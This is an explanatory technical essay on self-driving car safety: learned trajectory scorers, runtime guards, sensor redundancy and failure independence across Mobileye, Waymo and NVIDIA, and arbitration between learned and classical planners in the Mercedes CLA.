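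In this form, a rule against collisions is only a preference. Suppose the network predicts scores of 0.99 for avoiding a collision, 0.99 for time to collision and 0.3 for progress if the car brakes, and 0.5, 0.5 and 1 if it holds its speed. Both options score full marks for comfort and are otherwise equal. With $w_2$ at 0.5 and $w_4$ at 5, braking has a cost of −10.67 and holding speed has a cost of −10.91, so the car holds its speed despite a predicted 50% chance of a collision. If $w_2$ is raised to 1, the car brakes.

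| Version | Stays on drivable area | NAVSIM score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only, 4,096 trajectories | 88.8% | 79.7 |
| The same, filtered while driving using perceived objects and lanes | 89.1% | 79.9 |
| Distillation, 4,096 trajectories | 91.5% | 82.6 |
| Distillation, 8,192 trajectories | 91.7% | 83.0 |
| The same, with tuned weights | 96.1% | 85.7 |
| The same, also trained to predict progress | 96.0% | 86.5 |

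Li and colleagues cite the top three rows as an argument for distillation, since filtering at runtime gained 0.2 points and distillation gained 2.9. This is reasonable evidence that rules work badly when they rely on poor perception, but it doesn't settle whether distillation is better. Look's textbook planners, described in the previous section, beat UniAD's learned planner using UniAD's own perception. The largest improvement in staying on the road also came from reweighting the predictions while driving. Keeping the marks separate made the reweighting possible, and training on the single overall score gave only 80.2.

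Later planners kept the learned scorer and improved other parts of the system. *Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) added rules for traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans, and reached 91.0 on the original score with a larger camera network. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), subtitled "Scoring is All You Need", takes the same approach. DriveSTA, from November 2026, generates 64 candidates for each scene instead of using a fixed list, and scores 95.6 when trained with additional synthetic scenes.

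DriveSTA scored 95.6 overall, higher than the human drivers' 94.8, because it made more progress. The human drivers got full marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while DriveSTA got 99.3 and 99.1.

### Why violations remain

Training lowers the network's average error over the scenes in the training set. That average can be low even if the network drives badly in a few scenes, and training does not limit what the network does in a scene unlike any of them. A network trained to stop at red lights may therefore stop at nearly all of them and still run some. US regulators opened an inquiry into Tesla's system over violations of this kind.

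Most of DriveSTA's errors occur when its learned scorer selects a poor trajectory even though a better one is available. In the best version that Rao and colleagues tested without the refinement stage, the best of the 64 candidates averaged 99.8, but the selected trajectory averaged 95.1 and scored zero in 1.65% of scenes, about 200 of 12,146. A runtime collision check could catch some of these failures, and it would almost always have a good alternative to choose from.

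Such a check keeps any trajectory that breaks a rule from reaching the controls, but only if the scene description is correct and other road users stay within the assumed limits. The first condition fails with the dark trailer. The check also enforces only the rules that somebody wrote. The five-rule guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues has no rule about school buses, so it would let a car drive past a bus that had stopped on the other side of the road with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, provided no child was yet near the car's path.

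### DriveSafer: both at once

Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, added training penalties and runtime guidance to DiffusionDrive to reduce what they call catastrophic failures, scenes with a NAVSIM score of zero. They used the penalties described above and also trained the network to predict where other road users will go.

At runtime, the system takes the network's first choice and generates variations with speeds about 5% higher or lower, slightly different headings and sideways shifts of less than a metre. It adds the network's second and third choices, checks all of them against the map and the predicted positions of other road users, and follows the safest.

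Catastrophic failures fell 48%, from 653 to 340 of 12,146 scenes. Scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell by more than 65%, from 448 to 154, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The collision score barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3, as did the time-to-collision score, from 94.7 to 94.6.

The map probably explains much of this pattern. The runtime step assumes the car knows its position to within a fraction of a lane, and it checks candidates against the same map the benchmark uses to judge road departures. Avoiding collisions requires predicting what other people will do, which is harder. The 154 remaining departures may have occurred in scenes where every variation also left the road, since the variations stay close to the network's own choices.

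Sural and Rajkumar tested only the complete system, so their results can't separate the effect of training from that of the runtime step. *GuideFlow* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar planner that offers a better comparison. Its network turns random noise into a trajectory over 100 small steps. The runtime correction replaces the half-finished trajectory with one that satisfies the constraints, then lets the network complete it. The training term penalises finished trajectories that break the constraints.

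On NAVSIM's hard test set, the planner scored 23.1 without either method, 25.1 with the runtime correction alone, 25.5 with the training term alone and 27.1 with both. The gains nearly add up, which suggests that the two methods fix mostly different mistakes. The training term alone raised the score from 40.0 to 45.3 in the reconstructed scenes, which place the car off its recorded path, but lowered it from 56.7 to 53.3 in the original scenes. The runtime correction alone raised both scores, to 44.7 and 57.1. The correction still can't guarantee that the planner follows the rules, because the network can drift back into a violation during the remaining steps.

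### A drone that relied on its guard

If a policy and a guard will work together, it seems sensible to train them together. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, tested this in November 2026 on a simulated drone flying through mazes. A small network reads lidar distances and proposes an acceleration. The safety layer moves that proposal towards the nearest allowed acceleration, much as the five-rule guard does, but here the allowed accelerations form an ellipse that keeps the drone inside mapped free space:

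$$(u-v)^{\top}M(u-v) \le 1$$

Here $u$ is the corrected acceleration, $v$ is the centre of the ellipse and $M$ sets its shape. The layer approximates the nearest point, although exact methods exist, by starting at the centre and taking ten steps towards the proposal, with a penalty that grows near the edge. Findeisen and colleagues proved that, with suitable step sizes, every step stays inside the ellipse, so stopping early reduces accuracy without making the result unsafe. The steps use only additions and multiplications, so training can pass error signals back through them to the network.

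The team trained one policy with the layer and another without it, then flew each with the layer on and off. The table shows how many flights out of 108 reached the goal.

| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer added | Trained without layer, no layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
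| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

Only six flights touched a wall, all in the top row, where the policy had trained with the layer but flew without it. All other unsuccessful flights ran out of time.

With little training data, adding the layer after training made the drone less useful than it was with no layer. In one maze, the layer stopped the drone. The lidar readings then stayed the same, so the network proposed the same acceleration and the layer reduced it to zero again. The policy trained with the layer had learned to propose accelerations that still moved the drone forward after correction, but this advantage disappeared with more data.

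At every amount of training data, the policy trained with the layer also flew worse when the layer was removed than the policy that had never had one. This is because the training objective depends mainly on the corrected command, so a poor proposal adds little penalty if the layer turns it into a good one. Findeisen and colleagues also included a term for the raw proposal, but gave it a tenth of the weight.

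For a car, such reliance would undermine the calculation from the dark trailer example, which multiplies the policy's error rate by the checker's. Training with the guard can raise the policy's own error rate, and the increase would show only when the guard fails or misses something. A developer who trains the two together should also test the policy with the guard switched off and count how often the guard intervenes when it is on. Even with the full data, the drone's layer changed about two fifths of the proposals.

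No drone touched a wall with the layer on, but this is much weaker evidence about cars. The mazes contained nothing that moved, the planner had a map of the free space, and a drone can stop and hover almost anywhere. The proof also covers only the motion that the model predicts, and in tests with gusts of wind, some flights left the safe region even though every command was allowed. The exact counts are uncertain because there were only three training runs and six mazes. The stall and the reliance on the guard are more likely to carry over to cars, since neither depends on anything specific to drones.

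### New laws, exceptions, audits and delay

If a city lowers its speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, engineers can update a runtime rule by changing a number, repeating their tests and sending out an update. The policy keeps proposing the old speed and the guard keeps reducing it, which is clumsy but legal. If the rule was built in through training, developers have to score the training trajectories again and retrain, and the network may still not comply. When Li and colleagues added their new rules to Hydra-MDP++, compliance with driving direction rose from 97.5% to 98.9%, but lane keeping, which they defined strictly as staying within half a metre of the lane's centreline, rose only from 65.5% to 67.2%.

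A car moved to a country that drives on the other side of the road needs new training data for its policy as well as new rules for its guard. With only the new rules, the guard would reject every proposal to drive on the wrong side, but the policy wouldn't learn to drive on the correct side, so the car would hardly move. If the signs look different, the guard's perception needs retraining too.

The need for exceptions favours training, or at least soft rules. If a lorry has broken down in a lane with a solid line beside it and an empty lane in the same direction beyond, an absolute rule against crossing the line would leave the car stuck, as with the puddle. In the version of the extended score that Hydra-MDP++ uses, lane keeping counts as much as progress. Waiting loses all the progress marks and going around loses all the lane-keeping marks, so both score 17/22. The second version of NAVSIM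 gives lane keeping less weight than progress. By the formula in *SparseDriveV2*, waiting then scores 11/16 and going around 14/16, so a network trained on that score would learn to pass. If the only way around leads into the oncoming lane, the direction term can fall to zero and reduce the whole score to zero, so the network learns to wait.

A runtime rule can include the exception, for instance through the ranked rules described earlier, but the checker then has to distinguish a broken-down lorry from one waiting at a red light. Human drivers use cues such as hazard lights or a driver standing at the roadside, which a network can learn from recordings. This is another reason for the guard to enforce only the collision rule, as suggested for the puddle.

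Runtime rules are much easier to audit than trained ones. An inspector can read the rule, see which version the car was running and replay the calculation for a particular moment. For a trained rule, the evidence is its violation rate on a set of tests, and that rate can change with every retraining. A network like Hydra-MDP records separate predictions for each trajectory, so an engineer can see that it predicted no collision, but not why.

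A simple guard adds hardly any delay, though avoiding delay is the usual argument for building rules into training instead. The drone's policy and safety layer together took 22 microseconds on a laptop processor, not counting sensing, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.3 millimetres in that time. Elaborate methods of improving the trajectory take far longer. DriveSTA's second stage, which refines all 64 candidates and scores them again, raised the forward pass from 149 to 349 milliseconds for a gain of less than half a point. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in those extra 200 milliseconds, more than twice the margin by which the car in the first example stopped short of the pedestrian.

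## Giving the guardian its own sensors

The car can't follow a rule without detecting the hazard, whether the rule sits in the policy's parameters or in a runtime guard. The checker in the dark trailer example had the right rule but relied on the policy's own features, so it missed the trailer too. The protection from a guardian's own perception depends on what the guardian still shares with the policy.

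### Degrees of separation

| What the guardian has | Failures it can catch | What it still shares with the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another output of the policy's network | Bad plans made from good features | Encoder, cameras, computer |
| Another network on the same cameras | Gaps in what one network learned | Darkness, glare, dirt on the lens, often the training data |
| Another type of sensor | Objects the cameras can't show or the policy can't recognise | Some bad weather, often the map, computer and power supply |
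| Its own computer and power supply | Crashed software, failed chips, lost power | Any blind spot in the perception |

The last row describes a separate kind of protection that a developer can combine with any of the others. Paired computers, such as those in Tesla's cars, protect against a failed chip, but if both run the same network on the same images, both will miss the trailer.

Engineers can also design two camera algorithms to fail in different ways. Mobileye describes detecting vehicles by their appearance in one image and, separately, by triangulation between several cameras. Triangulation doesn't require the software to know what a trailer looks like, but it needs visible points to match, and an unlit trailer at night has few. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) backs up its AI-based perception with a simpler path that uses no AI. The AI path contains several different models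 whose outputs can conflict, so a voter reconciles them, and a switch selects between the two paths. Every channel then depends on the voter and the switch, so both need to be simple enough to verify.

Hardware layouts can hide a similar dependence. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) describes camera, radar and lidar feeding a two-out-of-three arrangement of microcontrollers, four of which are on one control unit. The arrangement can tolerate a failed microcontroller, but a fault that cuts power to the control unit would stop all four.

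Some shared weaknesses don't appear on a wiring diagram. Two channels may use the same outdated map, or may have been trained on labels that left out the same kind of object.

### What a partial overlap costs

In the trailer example, the policy missed one hazard in 10,000 and the guardian one in 1,000, so full independence gave one joint miss in 10 million encounters. Now suppose the guardian misses 10% of the hazards that the policy misses:

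$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

That is a hundred times worse, and it would hardly show up in a test of the guardian alone. The shared misses make up only 1% of the guardian's misses, so its overall miss rate can still be one in 1,000.

| Share of the policy's misses that the guardian also misses | Joint misses |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 10 million |
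| 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100% (shared blind spot) | 1 in 10,000 |

An overlap of this size can arise between systems that have no parts in common. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in dense fog, where the policy misses 9% of hazards and the guardian 10%, and their errors in fog are independent. Fog alone then causes joint misses in 0.001 × 0.09 × 0.10 of encounters, or about one in 111,000. The policy can still have an overall miss rate of one in 10,000, and the guardian one in 1,000, if both do well in clear weather. Multiplying these averages understates the joint miss rate because they mix easy conditions with the few in which both systems miss far more hazards.

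The individual rates are hard to obtain. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that it isn't clear how to convert benchmark scores for object detectors into failures per demand, the figure a safety case needs. A perception error also doesn't always cause a crash. For example, missing a trailer in the next lane may do no harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has co-authors from Mobileye, argues that a model of crash rates has to include the factors that mask errors, such as other components or the traffic situation.

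### What radar and lidar add

Lidar sends out a pulse of light and times the reflection. A pulse that reaches the trailer 60 metres ahead returns after 0.4 microseconds, whether or not the trailer has lights and whether or not any network has learned what it is. Radar can measure distance in a similar way with radio waves, and it gets speed directly from the Doppler shift

$$\Delta f = \frac{2vf}{c}$$

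where $f$ is the radar's frequency, $v$ the closing speed and $c$ the speed of light. For a 77 GHz car radar approaching the trailer at 22.2 m/s, the shift is about 11.4 kHz.

A guardian that measures the 60 metres with lidar can apply the braking rule to the true distance, and will reject the policy's trajectory while the car can still stop. The five-rule guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues uses radar returns for the same reason. The check can also be fairly simple, whereas a second large camera network would be as hard to verify as the first. *Certified Control* argues that the classic runtime monitor is insufficient for self-driving cars. It tests an alternative, which includes lidar-based obstacle detection, in simulation and on a physical racecar.

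According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. A guardian with only radar and lidar can therefore enforce the collision rule but can't tell whether a light is red. It needs a camera to enforce the red-light rule, which reintroduces part of the common-cause problem.

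### What they cost

A radar or lidar return shows that something is there, but not whether the car needs to brake for it. Conventional car radar measures height poorly, so a steel sign gantry over the road can produce much the same return as a stopped trailer. Both are large metal objects that the car approaches at its own speed. If engineers make the guardian ignore stationary returns, it no longer brakes for gantries, but it also misses stopped trailers. Lidar can also produce false detections, such as when particles in the air reflect its light.

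With two channels, designers have to decide in advance what the car does when they disagree. Suppose the cameras show a clear road and the radar reports a solid object at 60 metres. If the guardian always acts on the radar, the car brakes for overhead gantries, possibly with a lorry close behind. If it always acts on the cameras, the radar adds nothing when the policy misses an obstacle. A milder response, such as easing off while the sensors take more measurements, helps if there is time. If the object is a trailer, a car travelling at 80 km/h has a little over a second before it must brake hard.

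### Mobileye's separate channels

Mobileye has built its approach around this problem. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. Each car's sensor channel builds a complete model of the surroundings. The production design uses the camera channel as its base and adds the radar-lidar channel for safety.

The usual alternative is sensor fusion, which combines all the sensors' data into one model of the scene. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* calls sensors used this way complementary, not redundant. If that model leaves out the trailer, there is no second model that might include it.

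In their 2017 paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed that three subsystems, each based on a different technology, decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each subsystem misses one danger in 1,000 and falsely reports danger in one safe situation in 1,000, and all errors are independent. The combined error rates then depend heavily on the voting rule.

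| The car brakes when danger is reported by | Missed dangers | Needless braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one subsystem | 1 in 1 billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| At least two | 3 in 1 million | 3 in 1 million |
| All three | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, Shashua made the same point about the first rule, which triples the rate of needless braking. Of the three rules, only the majority rule improves on a single subsystem in both columns.

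### Primary, guardian and fallback

A majority vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but there may be no majority if three subsystems draw the lane in three different places. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz deal with this by giving the subsystems different jobs. The primary and the fallback each propose a lane or trajectory, and the guardian only judges whether the primary's proposal is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback's.

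Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that if each subsystem fails with probability $\epsilon$ or less, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of order $\epsilon^2$. The reason is that one failure is never enough. The car can end up with a bad trajectory in only three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian approves it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
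- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

Each case needs at least two failures, so the total is at most $3\epsilon^2$. For braking, the scheme gives the same result as a vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. If camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, it follows the lidar, whose output must match one of theirs.

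The scheme can use an end-to-end policy as the primary, but the fallback then needs as much attention as the guardian. If the fallback plans from the policy's cameras, it may drive into the trailer that the guardian has just detected. Braking hard in the lane avoids this because it doesn't require knowing what is ahead, but it is a poor choice on a motorway. Mobileye itself gives end-to-end driving a smaller role. In its slides, it calls a network that outputs control commands directly acceptable as a redundant component with a fairly short time between failures.

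*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a related arrangement in BMW's Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3. The main channel plans for comfort using fused data from all the sensors, while the individual sensor channels supply separate safety limits. If the car violates two or more of these limits, it switches to a fallback trajectory.

### Fewer hours of validation, if the failures are independent

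Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye set a target of one safety-critical sensing error per billion hours of driving. An average American driver, at under 300 hours a year, would need more than three million years to drive that many hours. Testing a complete system directly against this target would take more than a billion hours of recordings.

Their shortcut relies on a weaker condition than full independence. Two subsystems may fail together up to $c$ times as often as chance would predict:

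$$P(\text{both fail}) \le c \, P(\text{first fails}) \, P(\text{second fails})$$

If each subsystem has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of at most $p$, the majority vote has a total error rate of at most $6cp^2$, half from misses and half from false alarms. With $c = 1$, reaching one error in a billion hours requires $p$ to be about one in 77,000 hours. A developer can test each subsystem separately against that easier target, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that around 100,000 examples are needed instead of a billion. *True Redundancy* makes the same argument with tens of thousands of hours instead of hundreds of millions.

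The earlier example, in which the guardian missed 10% of the policy's misses instead of 0.1%, corresponds to $c = 100$. Each subsystem would then have to be ten times better, making about one error in 775,000 hours. That is still far less than a billion hours, so the method can still work with considerable overlap, provided the developer knows how much there is.

Testing the subsystems separately can't measure that number. Suppose a developer assumes $c = 1$, validates each subsystem at one error in 77,000 hours, and the true value is 100. The car would then make a critical error about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target rate. Any given pair would miss the same hazard only once in about 60 million hours, so 100,000 hours of recordings would almost certainly contain no joint miss.

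Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that $c$ is low because of how the sensors work, but they don't measure it. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects interfere with radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect it to make cameras miss objects and lidar report phantom ones, so the two would rarely make the same kind of error. They add that a car surrounded by phantom objects will drive slowly, which makes a needless stop less dangerous. These are sensible reasons to expect some independence, but fog also shortens lidar's range, so both sensors can still miss the same trailer, as in the calculation above. In describing its safety method, Mobileye nevertheless calculates the probability of missing an object by multiplying the two channels' miss rates.

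*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points to another limit on redundancy. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics and software, lets developers lower the integrity level of redundant channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement on its own, so two channels that each fall short can't be combined to comply. A working detector that fails to recognise a trailer comes under a different standard, ISO 21448, so this rule doesn't refute Mobileye's calculation. But it shows that engineers elsewhere in the industry are reluctant to rely on multiplying two mediocre figures.

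A more direct test is to collect hazards that the policy missed and count how many the guardian missed too. If the policy misses one hazard in 10,000, finding 300 misses takes about 3 million encounters. If the guardian caught all 300, the developer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of the hazards the policy misses, which supports a joint miss rate, where both systems miss the same hazard, below one in a million. Supporting a joint miss rate below one in 10 million would take about 3,000 policy misses and 30 million encounters.

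The developer also needs a record of what was on the road. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe labelling recordings automatically, using powerful lidar and knowledge of what happened next. Later frames help because an object that both channels missed at 60 metres may be obvious at 10. If the labels came only from the same sensors at the same moment, joint misses would not be counted.

### What Mobileye ships in 2026

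Mobileye's sales still come overwhelmingly from systems that assist a human driver. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), the company expected to ship a little over 39 million EyeQ chips and slightly under 60,000 units of SuperVision in 2026. SuperVision, its most advanced driver-assistance product on the road, builds on the camera channel and requires the driver to keep watching.

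Chauffeur, which lets the driver look away, and Drive, for robotaxis, had not yet launched. According to AllMind AI's *MBLY Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, Mobileye planned to put its eyes-off system into production in early 2027. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026) reports that by early November 2026, robotaxis with Mobileye's system were carrying the public in Hamburg with safety drivers. Mobileye had also begun closed-track tests in Orlando and secured approval for public deployment in Norway. A year earlier, it had said that fully driverless US deployments were on schedule to begin in 2026.

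The tens of millions of cars with EyeQ chips can therefore provide a great deal of evidence about camera errors, but little about whether the two channels fail independently. Measuring a joint failure rate requires cars that carry both channels.

### The camera-only reply

Supporters of camera-only driving, the approach Tesla has chosen, reply that extra sensors create errors of their own. When the radar reports an obstacle and the cameras show a clear road, the software needs a rule for which to follow, and any such rule will sometimes be wrong.

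This is a fair criticism of a car with two channels, as the gantry and the trailer show. It is weaker against three, because a majority vote reduces both kinds of error if the failures are reasonably independent. Removing the radar also removes the disagreement but not the cameras' error. With cameras alone, the car has no other reading to check against the empty object list, and it hits the trailer. A camera-only car also has to settle disagreements if its guardian is a second network.

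Mobileye accepts part of the objection. It says in *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that fusing the sensors makes driving more comfortable but is bad for safety, so it keeps them separate. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give another reason, which they call shortcut learning. In their toy problem, a network has to predict a value of +1 or −1 from three sources, each wrong with probability $\epsilon$. Two of them, representing radar and lidar, show the value directly. The third, representing the camera, reveals it only when the network multiplies three inputs together.

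Training a separate network on each source and taking a majority vote reduces the error to the order of $\epsilon^2$. A single network trained on all the sources quickly learns to use the easy ones, which are right nearly every time, so it has little training signal left for learning the hard one, the camera. The network's error stays at $\epsilon$ for about $1/\epsilon$ times as long as learning from the camera alone would take, or a thousand times as long if the error rate is one in 1,000. The toy problem assumes independent errors and doesn't show how large the effect is in a real car, but it gives developers a reason to check whether a policy that receives lidar, radar and camera data uses all three.

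Waymo fuses its sensors and defends having all of them. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more removed. He gave no figures, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour its head start. Waymo's more than 200 million driverless miles show that a car with fused sensors can work at scale, but not how much of the result is due to lidar, since Waymo also relies on detailed maps and a separate validation layer. Measuring what radar and lidar contribute would require running the same policy and guardian with and without them, and counting missed hazards and needless braking.

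## Running a learned planner and a classical planner side by side

The simplest fallback after a guardian rejects a trajectory is to brake hard. DRIVE AV, the NVIDIA software behind Mercedes-Benz's new driver-assistance system, instead keeps a second planner running alongside the learned one. This extends the Simplex pattern by using a whole classical stack as the simple controller.

### One driving cycle

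Suppose the car is travelling at 40 km/h on a street with two lanes in its direction, and a lorry has double-parked in its lane 40 metres ahead.

NVIDIA uses an end-to-end stack for what it calls "core driving", running a model from the Alpamayo family, which includes the Alpamayo 1.5 model described earlier. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in January 2026 that Alpamayo was trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out" (Axios, *ChatGPT moment for physical AI*, 2026). In this scene, the model might propose moving into the free lane and passing the lorry.

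The classical stack works on the same scene in parallel. NVIDIA's safety report describes conventional driving software in which more than 20 neural networks and other algorithms detect obstacles, free space, traffic lights, stop lines and lane edges. The software combines these into a scene description called the World Model, then generates a set of trajectories, scores them and picks the best. Suppose it picks a smooth stop behind the lorry.

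At an industry summit in September 2026, Matt Cragun, a product director at NVIDIA, described how the car chooses between the two trajectories. An arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). Control software then turns the selected trajectory into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data.

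### What runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The largest Alpamayo model, Alpamayo 2 Super, is too big to run in a car. It was announced in August 2026 and has 34 billion parameters, which Cragun said NVIDIA reduces to about 2 billion for use on the road. NVIDIA does this by distillation and by quantisation, which stores parameters with fewer bits. The smaller model probably won't match the original in every scene, so test results for the large model are only indirect evidence of how the car will drive.

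Cragun described this design running on DRIVE AGX Thor, a car computer that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second. Hogan reports in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro* that the Mercedes-Benz system has a chip that performs 254 trillion, which is NVIDIA's figure for the older DRIVE AGX Orin. The CLA, the first model to get the software, may therefore run a different version of this design. Hogan and TechInformed (2026) both report that the Mercedes-Benz system uses Alpamayo, but NVIDIA's announcement of the CLA software doesn't name it.

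Hogan lists ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. If the classical stack reads the radars, it might detect the dark trailer, provided it doesn't ignore returns from stationary objects. If both stacks run on the same chip, a fault in it could stop both. The driver would then have to take over, which is acceptable only because this is a Level 2 system.

Customers have hardly used it yet. In January 2026, NVIDIA expected a US launch in the first quarter and a European one in the second, according to TechInformed. *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech* (Bierenkoven) describes the current US plan as early access for selected California owners in December 2026 and a wider release in spring 2027. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reported on 20 November that Germany's vehicle authority had approved the system.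 Early access in Stuttgart and Munich also starts in December, and the German launch is planned for the first half of 2027. Mercedes-Benz already offers a system with the same name in China, but developed that version with Momenta, according to EVMagz, so its record there is not evidence about DRIVE AV.

### Halos and the Safety Force Field

Hogan describes Halos as a layer of hard-coded rules around Alpamayo, so that stopping at a stop sign is a fixed rule and not just a strong tendency. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the name for a much broader safety programme that includes chips, an operating system, simulation tools and a laboratory that inspects partners' products.

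Halos Applications, one of three parts of the Halos operating system, is the closest match to Hogan's layer. NVIDIA says Halos Applications contains "deterministic, rule-based functions", along with perception and active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The other two parts provide a certified software foundation and standard connections to the sensors and the vehicle. The foundation isolates safety-critical functions from faults elsewhere, which helps if a program crashes but not if a working program produces a bad trajectory.

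NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, published in 2019, could serve as one of these rule-based functions. It assigns every road user a safety procedure, such as braking firmly while staying in the lane. A road user's "claimed set" is the space it would occupy at each moment while carrying out that procedure. As long as two claimed sets don't overlap, both road users can still stop without touching. Once the sets start to overlap, each road user must do at least as much to separate them as its safety procedure would.

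For two cars driving towards each other at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, with braking $a_1$ and $a_2$, the claimed sets stay apart while the gap satisfies

$$d > \frac{v_1^2}{2a_1} + \frac{v_2^2}{2a_2}$$

For two cars approaching each other at 15 and 10 m/s, both braking at 5 m/s², the minimum gap is 32.5 metres. The five-rule guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues assumes that the oncoming car won't brake, so it would require 62.5 metres, before any allowance for delay. The smaller gap makes it easier to deal with oncoming traffic on a narrow street, but it is enough only if the other driver brakes too.

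There is no public evidence that the Safety Force Field is in the CLA. NVIDIA doesn't mention it in its announcement of the CLA software, its description of the Halos operating system or its DRIVE AV product page. NVIDIA does use a related technique outside the car. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues describe analysing simulated drives with "safety zones", which identify the obstacles that matter to a driving task. The car may also contain a method derived from the 2019 one under another name.

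### Three descriptions of the arbiter

Cragun, Huang and Hogan describe the relationship between the two stacks differently, and the differences would matter on the road.

| Source | When the classical stack prevails | What happens with the dark trailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cragun, NVIDIA | The arbiter rates its trajectory higher | The car brakes if the rating uses objects that the classical stack detects |
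| Huang, NVIDIA | The system isn't confident in the situation | The car may hit the trailer, because the policy is confident and wrong |
| Hogan, reporter | The learned trajectory would break a fixed rule | The car brakes if the classical stack detects the trailer |

TechInformed quotes NVIDIA chief Huang as saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low. The three accounts could all loosely describe the same mechanism. An arbiter might veto trajectories that break fixed rules, rate the rest and favor the classical planner's trajectory when confidence is low. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo but gives no criteria for them.

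NVIDIA hasn't published the arbitration criteria, how often the classical stack overrides the learned planner, or how often it does so needlessly. Topan and colleagues give example targets, including no more than one needless emergency braking at high speed per 10,000 hours. These targets illustrate how to write a safety requirement and are not measured results.

Without this information, even an ordinary mistake is hard to interpret. La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* describes a test drive in which the car turned right a little too briskly and a cyclist had to swerve around it. The learned stack may have proposed the turn and the arbiter approved it, which would suggest that the check was too weak. Or the turn may have come from the classical stack, which would suggest that the fallback itself needed work. A passenger can't tell which happened, but NVIDIA's engineers could find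 out from a log of both trajectories and the arbiter's choice.

### Why five stars don't measure the second stack

The CLA has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme. NVIDIA credits part of this score to the car's active safety features, including emergency braking, which also works when a person is driving. Euro NCAP tests such features in scripted situations, such as a dummy pedestrian crossing the car's path, and combines the results with those from crash tests.

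None of this evidence compares the learned stack driving alone with the two stacks driving together. A car with good emergency braking and no learned planner could earn the same five-star rating. The CLA also received its rating months before Germany approved the point-to-point system, so German buyers can learn little from it about how well that system drives.

### Pass the lorry or stop behind it?

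In the scene with the double-parked lorry, passing and stopping are both safe, so the arbiter needs a criterion besides collision checking to choose between them. If it always picks the slower plan, the car waits behind the lorry until its driver returns. If it rewards progress, the car passes, but it may also take narrower gaps elsewhere.

The arbiter also has to decide in time. Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h has an obstacle 40 metres ahead. A comfortable stop at 3 m/s² takes 20.6 metres, and a three-second lane change at constant speed takes 33.3 metres. Ignoring clearances, the car has 0.6 seconds to start the lane change and about 1.7 seconds to start the stop. If the arbiter keeps switching between them, the car can run out of room for the lane change and then for the comfortable stop, leaving only hard braking.

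Once the car is halfway into the next lane, the plan to stop in its original lane is out of date, and stopping immediately would block both lanes. Both planners therefore need to plan from the car's actual position, speed and steering angle in every cycle, even when the other is in control. The arbiter can then compare what each planner would do next, and a handover starts without a jerk. The switching margin described earlier for one planner's candidates also helps when switching between planners.

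Averaging the two trajectories can produce a path that is worse than either. Suppose a lorry 2.5 metres wide is centred in the lane ahead. The learned path passes it 3 metres to the left of the lane's centre, while the classical path stays on the centre, behind the lorry. The average path runs 1.5 metres to the left, where a car 1.8 metres wide would overlap the lorry by 65 centimetres.

### SAH-Drive: rules first, learning when needed

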